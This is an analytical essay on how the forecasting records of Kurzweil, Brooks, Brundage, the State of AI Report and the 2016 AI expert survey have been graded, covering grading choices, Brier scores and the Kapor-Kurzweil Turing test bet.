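Kurzweil's own figures are far higher. In January 2010, according to IEEE Spectrum, he marked 89 of 108 predictions for 2009 entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct" because they would come true within a few years. Together these make 102 of 108, or 94%. He rated three of the rest partially correct, two about ten years off and one wrong. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, published that October, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 predictions from the same book for the same year. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong. The first two groups make up 127 of 147, or 86%. He was still quoting 86% in an interview with Fortune (2017).

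Most of the gap between Kurzweil's grades and those of Armstrong's volunteers comes from how each side read the claims. Lateness explains only a small part of it, because the 12 "essentially correct" predictions make up 8% of Kurzweil's list and the volunteers had also allowed two extra years.

One of the predictions for 2009 was that three-dimensional chips would be in common use. Kurzweil first defended it by saying that many if not most semiconductors then in production were 3D chips. John Rennie, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum critique, replied that they were a niche product, found in some memory chips, image sensors and a few other devices. In his October essay, Kurzweil claimed only that most chips for image sensors and microscopic mechanical devices were three-dimensional. He also cited a forecast that chips stacked with a leading 3D technique would reach 6% of the semiconductor market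 by 2015. It's hard to see how chips expected to have 6% of the market in 2015 were common in 2009.

The translating telephone is a closer case. Kurzweil expected it to be in common use for many language pairs in 2009, but by his own account none was commercially available as of June that year. He defended the claim by citing phone apps that came out that year, such as Jibbigo, which translated between Spanish and English and added Japanese, Chinese and Iraqi versions in 2010. The technology arrived roughly on time, but few people can have used it by the end of 2009, and it didn't yet cover many language pairs.

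Kurzweil also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and he marked this "essentially correct". He included the printer on a person's desk to get near a dozen, and he expected to pass that number soon because multicore processors would contain two, four or eight computers each. A commenter on Armstrong's results objected that a multicore processor is still one computer.

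In these cases Kurzweil looked for a reading of his words that fitted something already on sale, while Armstrong's volunteers tried to work out what the words would have led someone to expect in 1999. The volunteers' approach is better for deciding whether to rely on his later dates, because people planning around a forecast have only its words to go on. But volunteers may not know how far a technology has spread, and nobody showed them Kurzweil's evidence. Another commenter proposed showing it to them and seeing how many marks changed, which would have been a good test.

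### How far the percentage depends on the grader

Kurzweil divided the same predictions into 108 claims in one count and 147 in another, while Armstrong divided them into 172, and the division affects the result. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted these as two claims. One of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true, but wondered whether the second deserved any credit, since it was bound to be true if there were no intelligent roads. Splitting can also hurt a forecaster, because if three claims all depend on a fourth, one mistake is counted four times.

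Partial credit affects scores even more. A grader who required every part of a prediction for 2009 to be right gave Kurzweil 10–20%. Another strict grader reviewed several professional futurists, taking Kurzweil's predictions from a list on Wikipedia. That reviewer gave Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. The same reviewer also graded nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004. About half were right as written, and seven or eight were right if predictions that were broadly on the right lines also counted. A difference of 30 or 40 percentage points between two forecasters therefore means little if different people graded them.

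Comparing Kurzweil with older writers has the same problem. In 2022 Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, graded predictions by three science fiction authors. Leaving out the ambiguous ones, it judged 23 of Isaac Asimov's 52 correct (44%), 129 of Arthur C. Clarke's 277 (47%) and 13 of Robert Heinlein's 35 (37%). Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who writes about long-term forecasts, had asked for the study and concluded in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* that long-range prediction looks less hopeless than people often assume. Leaving out those marked "cannot decide", 48% of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 26% of those for 2019 were judged correct. He therefore looks about as accurate as Clarke over ten years and less accurate than Heinlein over twenty. But the writers predicted different things and different people graded them, so I would not read much into the ranking.

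A percentage score counts bold and obvious claims equally, even if each is graded fairly. The volunteers' highest-rated claim for 2019 was that the human underclass would continue to be an issue. The second-highest was that people would try to protect their privacy with strong encryption while databases recorded almost every move they made. Armstrong defended both as less obvious in 1999 than they look now, and he may be right about the privacy claim, but neither takes much knowledge of AI to predict.

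Kurzweil gave no probabilities, but we can calculate a Brier score by assuming he was certain of every claim. If we also count the "weakly" true or false claims as simply true or false and drop the undecided ones, he scores 0.52 for 2009 and 0.74 for 2019. Rejecting every claim would have scored 0.48 for 2009 and 0.26 for 2019, and always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. The assumption is unfair to Kurzweil, who presumably did not give every claim a 100% chance, but on the 2019 list, rejecting every claim would have been much more accurate than believing the book.

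Armstrong points out that a detailed, invented statement about life in ten years' time has much less than an even chance of being true, so even 30% accuracy is far better than chance. That seems right, but nobody has measured how much better. Some readers suggested baselines. One had marked his agreement or disagreement in the margins of the book as a schoolboy and hoped to find his copy. Another proposed using Joseph McMoneagle as a control. McMoneagle published a book of predictions in 1998 that he said he had obtained by psychic "remote viewing", including one that the average machine in 2008 would have 128 megabytes of memory. The comparison would be useful because a forecaster who can't beat a psychic on similar claims has shown no special insight.

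### The failed claims for 2019, seven years later

The volunteers' marks also don't distinguish a claim that came true five years late from one that never came true. The table therefore revisits eight claims that were false in 2019, or at best far from fully true, and compares them with the world in December 2026. I chose them for variety, so the proportions in the table are not estimates for the full list.

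| Claim for 2019 | Situation in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People are beginning to have relationships with automated personalities | Many people use chatbots as companions and tutors | Late |
| Self-driving cars are widespread | Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but people still drive most cars | Partly late |
| Neural networks and genetic algorithms take up most computing | Neural networks use a large and growing share, genetic algorithms very little | Late for one, wrong for the other |
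| Most teaching takes place at a distance | Briefly true in many places in 2020, because of the pandemic | Still wrong |
| Phone calls routinely project 3D images into the eye | People make video calls on flat screens | Still wrong |
| A convincing artificial sense of touch is widely available | Nothing close to this is on general sale | Still wrong |
| Three-dimensional lattices of nanotubes are common in computer circuits | Manufacturers still build chips from silicon | Still wrong |
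| Life expectancy is over 100 | About 79 years in the United States | Still wrong |

The verdict on the first claim changed quickly. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) noted that exchanges with on-screen figures were still very limited, such as choosing from five written replies in a video game. Three or four years later, people could talk to a chatbot about almost anything. The same piece also listed the claim about life expectancy as a bad prediction. Life expectancy in the United States was then 78.9 years and has barely changed since.

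The claims that came true late are mostly about software, while those that are still wrong are mostly about materials, displays and the human body. A commenter on Armstrong's results had already noted in 2020 that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology, and that his projections about software held up much better. His date of 2029 is mainly a claim about software, so the overall 24% for 2019 may be too pessimistic a guide to it. But the evidence for this pattern is weak, because people noticed it only after seeing the results, and a few advances in neural networks settled the handful of software claims together.

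Two simple theories about Kurzweil's errors will soon be testable. If he is consistently ten years early, most of his 2019 claims should be true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, they should be true by 2039, because he made them 20 years ahead. So far, the claims listed above fit neither theory well, because some came true within a few years of their date while others have hardly begun to.

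### Do his dates stand for decades?

Kurzweil argues that being a few years late should not count against him, because he specified his predictions by decade. He says his critics claim he is off by decades or centuries, not a few years, or that the things he predicts will never happen. He illustrates his argument with a film he made, in which a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. In that scenario he would lose his bet, but he asks whose vision of the future would have been correct.

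This argument has some merit. Under the absolute error in years, which the previous section recommended for forecasts that name a single date, Kurzweil would receive only a small penalty in that case, and someone who had said 2100 would receive a much larger one. A grader who marks both "false" loses the most useful part of the comparison, which is how far off each forecast was.

But the text reads as a description of specific years rather than decade-long windows. The passage that Rennie quotes begins "It is now 2009" and describes daily life in that year. Rennie also points out that timing is Kurzweil's own selling point, since he tells business audiences that most ventures fail by launching too early or too late. Anyone who had built a company around self-driving cars for 2009 would have gone bankrupt long before a ten-year window closed. When Fortune asked Kurzweil for a prediction that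 had failed, he named self-driving cars, then said the prediction was "not completely wrong" because experimental cars existed at the time.

The defence could still work if he applied it consistently and stated the end of the window before the results were in. Otherwise he could extend the window whenever a prediction was late, and no result could count against him. If a date of 2019 covers everything up to 2029, the claims in the table get three more years, but the ones about nanotubes and life expectancy will almost certainly fail anyway.

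### The bet on 2029

In his bet with Mitchell Kapor, Kurzweil did agree on a deadline and a way to settle his most important claim, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

The conditions are demanding. Kurzweil drew up the rules in consultation with Kapor, and they work as follows:

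- A committee of three, made up of Kurzweil, Kapor and a person acceptable to both, or their stand-ins, picks three human judges and three human "foils" who compete against the computer.
- Each judge interviews the computer and each foil by text for two hours, which comes to 24 hours of interviews per trial.
- At least two of the three judges must take the computer for a human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils.

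The computer has to meet both of the last two conditions before the end of 2029. The judges must also be people without machine-enhanced intelligence, which rules out a judge who uses a chatbot to choose questions.

A session consists of at least three trials, but the general rules do not specify how many the computer must pass, so the committee will have to decide. Passing every trial would be much harder than passing one, because even a computer that judges could not distinguish from the foils would sometimes rank below two of them by luck.

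Language models have already done well in easier versions of the test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had each judge chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a particular character, as the person 73% of the time. The bet allows two hours with each candidate, eight times as long as even a fifteen-minute version. In that time a judge can return to earlier answers, probe for contradictions and try many more subjects.

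The length of the test is closely tied to the dispute between Kapor and Kurzweil. Kapor argued that much of human knowledge comes from having a body and emotions and never gets written down, so a machine that learned from books would give itself away to a clever judge. Kurzweil thought no set of tricks could pass a properly designed test without fully human-level intelligence. A five-minute chat is weak evidence for either argument, because it mostly shows that a machine can keep up an impression for a short time, and people had seen weaker versions of that before. In 2014, contest organizers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, even though accepting the claim would have helped his side, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

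The bet therefore stays open. Kurzweil can win before the deadline only through a session held under the bet's rules, and there is no public report of one. Whoever calls for an early session has to pay for it, and the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, need not hold more than two before the final one in 2029. The Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) is about this bet, and its 525 forecasters have put the chance that a computer will pass at 85%. On another question, about a similar "long, informed, adversarial" test, their median date was May 2029, less than eight months before the bet's deadline.

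If Kurzweil wins the bet, the result will support his date more than his reasons for it. In 2002 he expected researchers to reach human-level software largely by reverse engineering the brain, using scanners the size of blood cells in its capillaries. The machines that now come closest to passing learned mainly from enormous amounts of text. Kurzweil did expect machines to read all of human literature, but only after they had mastered basic language. Kapor doubted that reading could ever be enough. If a machine trained mainly on text passes the full test, that will count more heavily against his argument than a pass in 2033 would count against Kurzweil's date. Kapor was more careful about timing than Kurzweil's film suggests. He wrote that it was impossible to foresee when, or even whether, a machine would fool a human judge, and he found it hard to believe it would happen "within our lifespan",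 but he never said it would take centuries.

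## Predictions their authors score each year: Brooks and others

Kurzweil graded his predictions for 2009 after the year was over. Rodney Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018, has scored them himself every January since, and plans to continue until 2050, when he will be 95. He dated each one as "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime". In the original post, Brooks wrote that his milestones for driverless cars were about "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations. He also expected to argue with people who claimed the events had already happened.

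A year later, Brooks (2019) introduced a colour code in *Predictions Scorecard*. Green means accurate, red means too pessimistic (the event came sooner than he said), and blue means too optimistic (it came later or still hasn't come). He used a lighter blue for no-earlier-than predictions that were technically right but had still not come true years later. Brooks (2025) added "hemming and hawing" for things that look like what he predicted but depend on people behind the scenes.

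In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall. He settled seven predictions ahead of their dates in July 2026. Six were no-earlier-than predictions, which he marked accurate, and the seventh was a "by 2026" prediction, which he marked too optimistic. Of the 19 still open, nine concern cars, seven robotics and AI, and three spaceflight.

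| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Accurate, called early |
| Robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Accurate, called early |
| Driverless taxi in a major US city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points | No earlier than 2032 | Open |
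| Conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Accurate |

The 2018 post is the best starting point for checking this record, because one date has since changed. Brooks originally expected the first, more restricted driverless taxi service in a major US city no earlier than 2022. The table in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) lists 2021 instead, probably by mistake. By his reading, the prediction was accurate with either date.

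### Calling a result early

Brooks ruled on the 50-city prediction almost 18 months before its deadline. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had served five major US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Amazon's Zoox ran smaller services in two cities, one of which Waymo already covered. To prove Brooks wrong, Waymo would have had to expand from ten cities to fifty during 2027, and he had heard of no plan to do so. Waymo had also just taken its cars off freeways after several safety incidents.

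This early call seems sound, because observers would see an expansion of that size coming. A taxi company needs vehicles, depots and staff in each new city, and Waymo usually announces its cities well in advance.

Brooks's prediction about robots for elderly people concerned a machine that could help someone get out of bed, wash and use the toilet. By July 2026 he knew of no demonstration that worked repeatedly for even one of these tasks. He had explained in January that no current robot could sense and control forces well enough to support a frail person safely. Even if a laboratory solved this in 2027, a company would still have to test the robot, manufacture it and persuade care providers to use it before the end of that year.

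This reasoning is somewhat circular. Brooks holds that robots need at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before they work 99.9% of the time. His predictions partly test that view, so he should not rely on it to score them. But people who expect much faster progress would probably also doubt that a robot could go from no reliable demonstration to general use in 18 months.

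Brooks's prediction about electric cars shows how scoring a forecast early can go wrong. He had said that they would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. In January 2023, he noted that their sales had grown 68% in a year and had reached 6% of the market. At that rate they would reach 28% in 2025, and he thought he might have been a year too pessimistic. He waited, because one strong quarter was not a trend. The actual share in 2025 was under 8.5%. A critic who had marked the prediction wrong in 2023 would have been mistaken. By July 2026 scoring it early was safer, because the share would have had to more than triple within months to reach 30% in time.

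An early call is therefore reasonable when the remaining steps would take longer than the remaining time even if everything went well, or when the only organizations that could bring the event about have given up. Brooks made his first early call for the second reason, after SpaceX moved a planned tourist flight around the Moon to a different rocket that would not be ready in time. In July 2026 he used the same reasoning against his own prediction that tourists would be making short trips to space more than once a week by 2026, because the two companies in that business had both stopped flying.

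Scoring a no-earlier-than prediction as correct before its date still biases the running total upward, because an early call can only add a success, while any failures in the same group of predictions have yet to appear. It would be better to record such a prediction as 98% or 99% likely to hold and settle it on its date.

### What a no-earlier-than prediction leaves out

A no-earlier-than prediction holds if nothing happens before its date. Someone who in 2018 expected no new technology before 2050 could therefore have agreed with all of Brooks's no-earlier-than predictions, and would have a record as good as his on those whose dates have passed.

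Brooks scores much better than the people he was arguing with. He keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that company executives and others had made by 2017. By his count in January 2026, 18 had come due and none had come true. This is good evidence that he judged the industry's promises correctly, but it doesn't show that he knew when the cars would arrive.

Probabilities would have made the comparison more informative. Suppose three people each judge ten events that Brooks says will not happen before a certain date. The table gives their average Brier scores.

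| Invented forecaster | Chance given to each event before its date | Brier score if none happens early | Brier score if one happens early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.098 |
| Cautious | 10% | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Enthusiastic | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The dismissive forecaster scores better if none of the events happens early, but a single early arrival is enough to put the cautious one ahead. Either could have written "no earlier than", so without probabilities nobody can tell which of them Brooks resembles.

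His wording also gives no idea how long the wait will be. Suppose two people agree that there is a 10% chance of a robot carer before 2028, but one gives it 60% by the end of 2032 and the other 15%. If there is still no such robot by then, their squared gaps for that date will be 0.36 and 0.02, but Brooks's rules would give both people a green mark for 2028. He now thinks robot carers are much further away than 2028, so he regards his own prediction as both accurate and too optimistic. The light blue colour was a sensible attempt to record this, but he never said how many years must pass before he applies it.

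### When a driverless taxi counts as driverless

The hardest prediction to score is Brooks's claim that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He has still left the prediction open, mainly because people at a remote centre help the cars when they get stuck.

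Brooks raised the objection about remote human help before driverless taxis carried paying passengers in San Francisco, so he didn't invent it to rescue his prediction. In January 2019, he wrote that a driverless taxi has no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020), he rejected Waymo's service in Chandler, Arizona, partly because a remote safety driver oversaw every ride. He also noted that Chandler is a suburb, that only approved customers could use the service, and that it stopped when it rained. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021), he listed questions for reporters to ask, including whether a remote person could stop the car or set a point for it to drive to.

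But the test did become stricter. The original prediction doesn't mention remote staff, and the 2019 wording rules out only a person who operates the car. Brooks accepts that Waymo's staff don't steer or brake. They give advice, such as telling a car to go around a parked truck. Only the 2021 questions clearly cover this kind of help.

Part of his argument is that investors expected driverless taxis to be cheap because nobody would have to pay a driver, and remote staff reduce that saving. He has also pointed to a risk that became visible in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm this. They crossed more than 7,000 such signals that day, and the requests piled up. Cars blocked junctions while waiting for answers, which a car with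 its own human driver would not have needed, and Waymo suspended the service.

However, a person who advises each car for only a few seconds can look after many cars, so operators could keep most of the saving. Brooks has reported that a car gets help every mile or two, but the companies do not publish figures. Any sensible operator will also keep someone on call. If any remote advice disqualifies a service, the prediction could still be scored as correct long after most taxis no longer have drivers.

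Brooks has not applied the rule evenly either. In July 2026 he counted services with remote helpers towards the 50-city prediction, which he was going to get right anyway, but not towards the 2032 prediction, where counting them might have given him a red mark.

The remaining issue is where Waymo picks up and drops off passengers. The company chooses the pick-up points, and Brooks complains that it rarely drops him at his door. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026) describes a ride that ended somewhere else even after he spent more than 20 minutes talking to customer support. A conventional taxi would have done better. But his 2018 table contrasted arbitrary points with marked stops like those for buses, and Waymo's service is much closer to arbitrary points.

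Brooks's best defence may be his requirement that the service be a sustainable business, since he published it with the prediction and outsiders could check it against Waymo's accounts. Without it, the prediction looks too pessimistic. If he had given a 10% chance of such a service before 2032, this one miss would have a squared error of 0.81, as much as 81 correct forecasts in which he gave an event a 10% chance and it didn't happen.

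### A conversational agent and a "next big thing"

Brooks has also scored himself strictly when doing so hurt his record. He predicted that people in 2025 would be using a conversational agent that "carries long term context" and does not easily fall into repeated patterns. In January 2024 he said half of this had happened, because people could talk to ChatGPT without noticing such patterns, but it remembered only the current conversation. Two years later, he marked himself too optimistic. He said an agent would need something like a memory of past events and should talk as if it understood people's lives, emotions and expectations.

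The second requirement was not in the 2018 prediction. Chatbots can now save facts about a user and draw on earlier conversations, so another scorer could reasonably mark the prediction as met. Brooks seems to judge machines strictly in general, not just when it helps him, but strict scoring does favor his broader view that technology advances more slowly than people think.

Brooks chose large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, as the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning. The obvious objection is that LLMs are deep neural networks, so they cannot technically be what comes after deep learning.

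Brooks can point to an explanation he gave in 2018, when a reader objected that deep learning would not go away. He replied that he didn't expect it to. He meant that there would be "a new poster child" for the power of AI, which applicants to graduate schools would mention more often than deep learning. LLMs fit that description very well. He had also said that researchers would already have published papers on the idea, and the key paper on the design behind LLMs dates from 2017. Read this way, the prediction succeeded, and its window of only five years made it riskier than any no-earlier-than claim.

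The prediction correctly anticipated a change in fashion, though. In January 2021, Brooks called GPT-3, the language model from which OpenAI later developed ChatGPT, an overhyped stupidity. At the start of 2023, he still thought the next big thing might be systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. He also admits that he was lucky with the date, because he had said no earlier than 2023 and ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022.

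Asked about his blind spots, Brooks names the arrival of LLMs and the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches, which averaged 38% a year for eight years. He also expected more progress than there has been on home robots, parcel delivery and care of the elderly. Scoring a list of dated predictions cannot account for developments the forecaster never thought to include. Brooks's 2018 tables, for example, have no entry for software that writes programs, translates or solves mathematical problems.

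In the text around the tables, Brooks wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly do "all sorts of things" that humans can do, and that AI would consist of solutions to single problems "for a long, long time". People now use one chatbot for programming, translation and medical questions. He could reply that it still lacks many abilities of a child, or even of a chimpanzee. The claim was one of the boldest in the post, but he never scores it in his yearly reviews because it has no date.

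### Brundage's forecasts with probabilities

In January 2017 the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage published forecasts for the end of that year and stated his confidence in each. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) consulted outside experts about the unclear cases. The Atari scores below are percentages of a professional game tester's score.

| Forecast for 2017 | Confidence | Outcome | Squared gap |
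|---|---|---|---|
| Best median score on Atari games is 300–500% | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| Best median score is 400–500% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Best mean score is 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| A program learns Atari games from 5% of the earlier data | 70% | True | 0.09 |
| Superhuman play at the game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Superhuman play in the Labyrinth test environment | 60% | True | 0.16 |
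| Impressive result in transferring learning between tasks | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| Deep learning in one of the top three StarCraft programs | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| No human defeats the Go program AlphaGo | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | True | 0.00 |

Brundage reported a Brier score of 0.22, barely better than the 0.25 he would have got by always saying 50%. But his calculation included twelve forecasts, one of which was a follow-up he had decided not to count. The eleven forecasts in the table average 0.21. Without the last two, which he called "freebies", the average is 0.26.

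His probabilities were quite good, even though this score sounds poor. They add up to 7.75 expected successes, and he had seven. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who stated these probabilities would expect a score of about 0.19, because most of the probabilities were close to 60% or 70%. The score mainly reflects his uncertainty about most of his forecasts, and eleven forecasts are too few to show much more.

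Brundage's Brier score also depends heavily on whether the Atari forecasts are judged at equal computing power. Ape-X, the system that settled the first two, reached a median score of 434% but used far more computing power than earlier systems. Among systems with resources comparable to those earlier ones, the best median was 223%. Marc Bellemare, the expert whom Brundage consulted on Atari, thought that a comparison at equal computing power would make all three forecasts about scores false. Brundage had not set that condition, so he counted them as true. If he had counted them as false, his Brier score would be 0.30.

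All four of his misses overestimated progress. He traced some to enthusiastic experts or fashionable research topics, and found he had done better when he extended a measured trend. Brooks's record cannot provide this kind of feedback because it shows whether he was wrong but not how confident he had been.

### Yearly forecasts without probabilities

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of AI research, business and politics, ends with about ten predictions for the following year. Its writers grade them in the next edition and explain each verdict. Of the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 that they have graded, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

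The writers argue that their record shouldn't be compared with a coin toss, because most of their predictions are about unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. They have a point, since a 48% success rate would be excellent if such events normally happened one time in ten. But they don't give their own probabilities or estimate how often such events occur, so readers can't tell how impressive the record is.

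They also say that predicting "nothing unusual happens" would score well. If we leave out the partial results, that prediction would have been right 23 times out of 56, or 41%, against 59% for the report. If we count them as misses, it would have been right 36 times out of 69, or 52%, against 48%. Whether the report beats this simple rule depends on how we count the 13 partial results, which are its writers' least certain verdicts. Five of them come from the latest ten predictions.

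Many of the misses came true later. In 2018 the writers predicted that within a year, access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. Brooks might have dated the same prediction "no earlier than 2020" and marked it green.

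## The 2016 expert survey's milestones, ten years on

In 2016, 352 machine learning researchers answered questions about when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. Because they gave probabilities, their forecasts are easier to score than those of Kurzweil or Brooks. One version of the questions covered the next ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

A team led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts invited all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 21% of them replied, between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Respondents had fewer citations on average than non-respondents (about 2,700 against 4,500) and had spent less time in the field, so the sample leans slightly towards junior researchers. Each person received four of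 the 32 tasks at random, so some tasks drew few answers. StarCraft, a strategy game, drew only 24.

The researchers had to say when each task would be "feasible", which meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Under this generous definition, a task can be feasible even if nobody attempts it, and a result from early 2027 could show that the task was already feasible in mid-2026. The definition also makes scoring harder, because observers can only guess what labs could have done from what they did.

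### Two ways of asking

The survey team split its sample for these tasks as it did for human-level AI. One half gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance (the fixed-probabilities framing), and the other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). The two framings again often produced different answers. Respondents asked for years gave a median of ten years for a 50% chance that AI could produce a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, while those asked for probabilities gave a median chance of only 27.5% within ten years.

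The two halves of the respondents differed most on tasks that seemed achievable soon. When one half was asked when AI would be able to sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes, the median answer was a 90% chance within six and a half years. The other half's median answer was a 50% chance within ten years.

AI Impacts lists the median answers for every task. In the fixed-probabilities framing, which asked for years, the median answer gave 15 tasks a 50% chance at exactly ten years. In the fixed-years framing, which asked for probabilities, the median ten-year chance was below 50% for seven of those tasks, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three. Respondents therefore tended to expect slower progress when asked for a probability, though not for every task.

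Grace and her colleagues combined the two halves of the sample and found that 20 of the 32 tasks had at least even odds of being feasible within ten years. By the plain medians, the count is 28 among people asked for years and 16 among people asked for probabilities. Adding up the median ten-year chances shows a similar split. The answers from people asked for probabilities imply 12.9 feasible tasks by mid-2026, while those from people asked for years imply about 18, if we join each task's three points with straight lines. If the true number is 15, the first group was too pessimistic and the second too optimistic, although both came from the same population and answered in the same two months.

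### From three answers to a curve

People in the fixed-probabilities half gave a chance for 2026 only if one of their dates fell in that year. To combine the two halves, the survey team fitted a curve to each person's three answers, showing the chance of feasibility in every year. They used a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, and chose the curve that came closest to the three points. They then averaged the curves at each year and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

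A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked the fits in the survey's 2023 round and found that more than 15% of them were extremely poor. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski switched to curves that match all three answers exactly, though, the average over all respondents barely changed.

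The medians for a school history essay show the same thing on a small scale. Respondents asked how many years it would take for the chance of success to reach 10%, 50% and 90% answered two, seven and fifteen. Straight lines between those points give a 65% chance at ten years, and a gamma curve close to all three gives about 71%. Respondents asked directly for the ten-year chance said 25%, so the framing of the question matters much more than the choice of curve.

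The method of averaging matters more than the choice of curve. Suppose three researchers give a task a 1%, 5% and 60% chance by 2026. The mean is 22% and the median is 5%. By 2050 they give it 30%, 90% and 99%, so the mean is 73% and the median is 90%. One enthusiast can pull the mean up in the early years, and one sceptic can hold it down in the later ones. Adamczewski found the same pattern in every question he examined, with the median starting below the mean and eventually overtaking it. He prefers the median in his own summary but says he has very little confidence that it is an improvement.

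The method of combining experts' answers can shift a date by a decade. For writing a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list, the median answer from respondents asked for a number of years was 30, or 2046. Grace and colleagues' averaged curve reaches 50% in 2049. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) also fitted gamma curves in *Forecasting AI Progress*, but they took the median of each of the curves' two parameters, and they report 2059 for the 2016 survey.

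### A first score after six and a half years

Levermore (2023), of Rethink Priorities, scored the survey in February 2023. He used only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the shortest horizon in the other half was still three years away. His method had four steps:

- Since "feasible" allows a lab up to a year to do the work, he took the forecasts for the first 5.5 years and compared them with what labs had publicly achieved after 6.5.
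- He judged each of the 32 tasks done or not done. Ten were done, and he was 90% confident that the true number lay between 7 and 15.
- He gave each task the last of its three probabilities whose date had passed. A task with a 10% chance at three years and 50% at ten counted as 10%.
- He averaged the squared gaps, which gave a Brier score of 0.21.

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* originally reported a score of 0.19, but readers persuaded its author to change two verdicts. He now counts the StarCraft milestone as not met, and the milestone of explaining a program's moves in a computer game as met.

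The experts had expected about nine tasks by then, so the overall pace was close to right. Levermore found that multiplying their predicted time to every task by 1.5 worsens the score to 0.27, and dividing it by 1.5 worsens the score to 0.29. He also assigned the forecasts to tasks at random, so that laundry might get the dates for poker, and this scored 0.31. He concluded that readers should trust the experts slightly more, both on the general pace and on which areas would advance fastest.

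The first half of that conclusion holds up better than the second. Ten tasks out of 32 is 31%, and a forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the experts. The experts' knowledge of the individual tasks therefore improved their score very little. Nobody in 2016 could have known the share would be 31%, however, and the experts deserve credit for getting the total about right. They also beat a forecaster who always said 50% (0.25) and one who gave every task no chance (0.31).

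Levermore suspected that his rounding was unfair to the experts. Reading the 5.5-year chances off straight lines between the stated points instead gives the experts a score of 0.216, which still doesn't beat a flat 31%. The pace comparison shows smaller differences under this method, with scores of 0.23 for dates stretched by a factor of 1.5 and 0.25 for dates shrunk by the same factor.

The shuffled score of 0.31 came from a single random draw. The average over all possible shuffles of his rounded probabilities is about 0.27, which makes the real forecasts look less impressive by comparison. We can also test the ordering directly. Four of the eight tasks that the experts gave at least a 50% chance were done, compared with six of the 24 they gave 10%. If the ten successes had fallen at random among the 32 tasks, at least four would have landed in the favoured eight about 19% of the time.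 The experts may have had some sense of which tasks would come first, but a result this good would not be rare by chance.

Six tasks account for 71% of the total squared gap between the experts' forecasts and the outcomes. The experts had given each a 10% chance, but all six were done: writing simple Python code, transcribing speech, rebuilding a scene from a video, explaining game moves, and answering two kinds of open-ended question.

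### Did the experts get the essay exactly right?

The essayist Scott Alexander graded the same answers in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and was at first much more impressed. He counted six tasks for which the experts' dates were too early and six for which they were too late, which suggests no bias in either direction. The forecast for the school essay struck him most. The median date for a 50% chance was 2023, and he judged that AI reached that standard that year.

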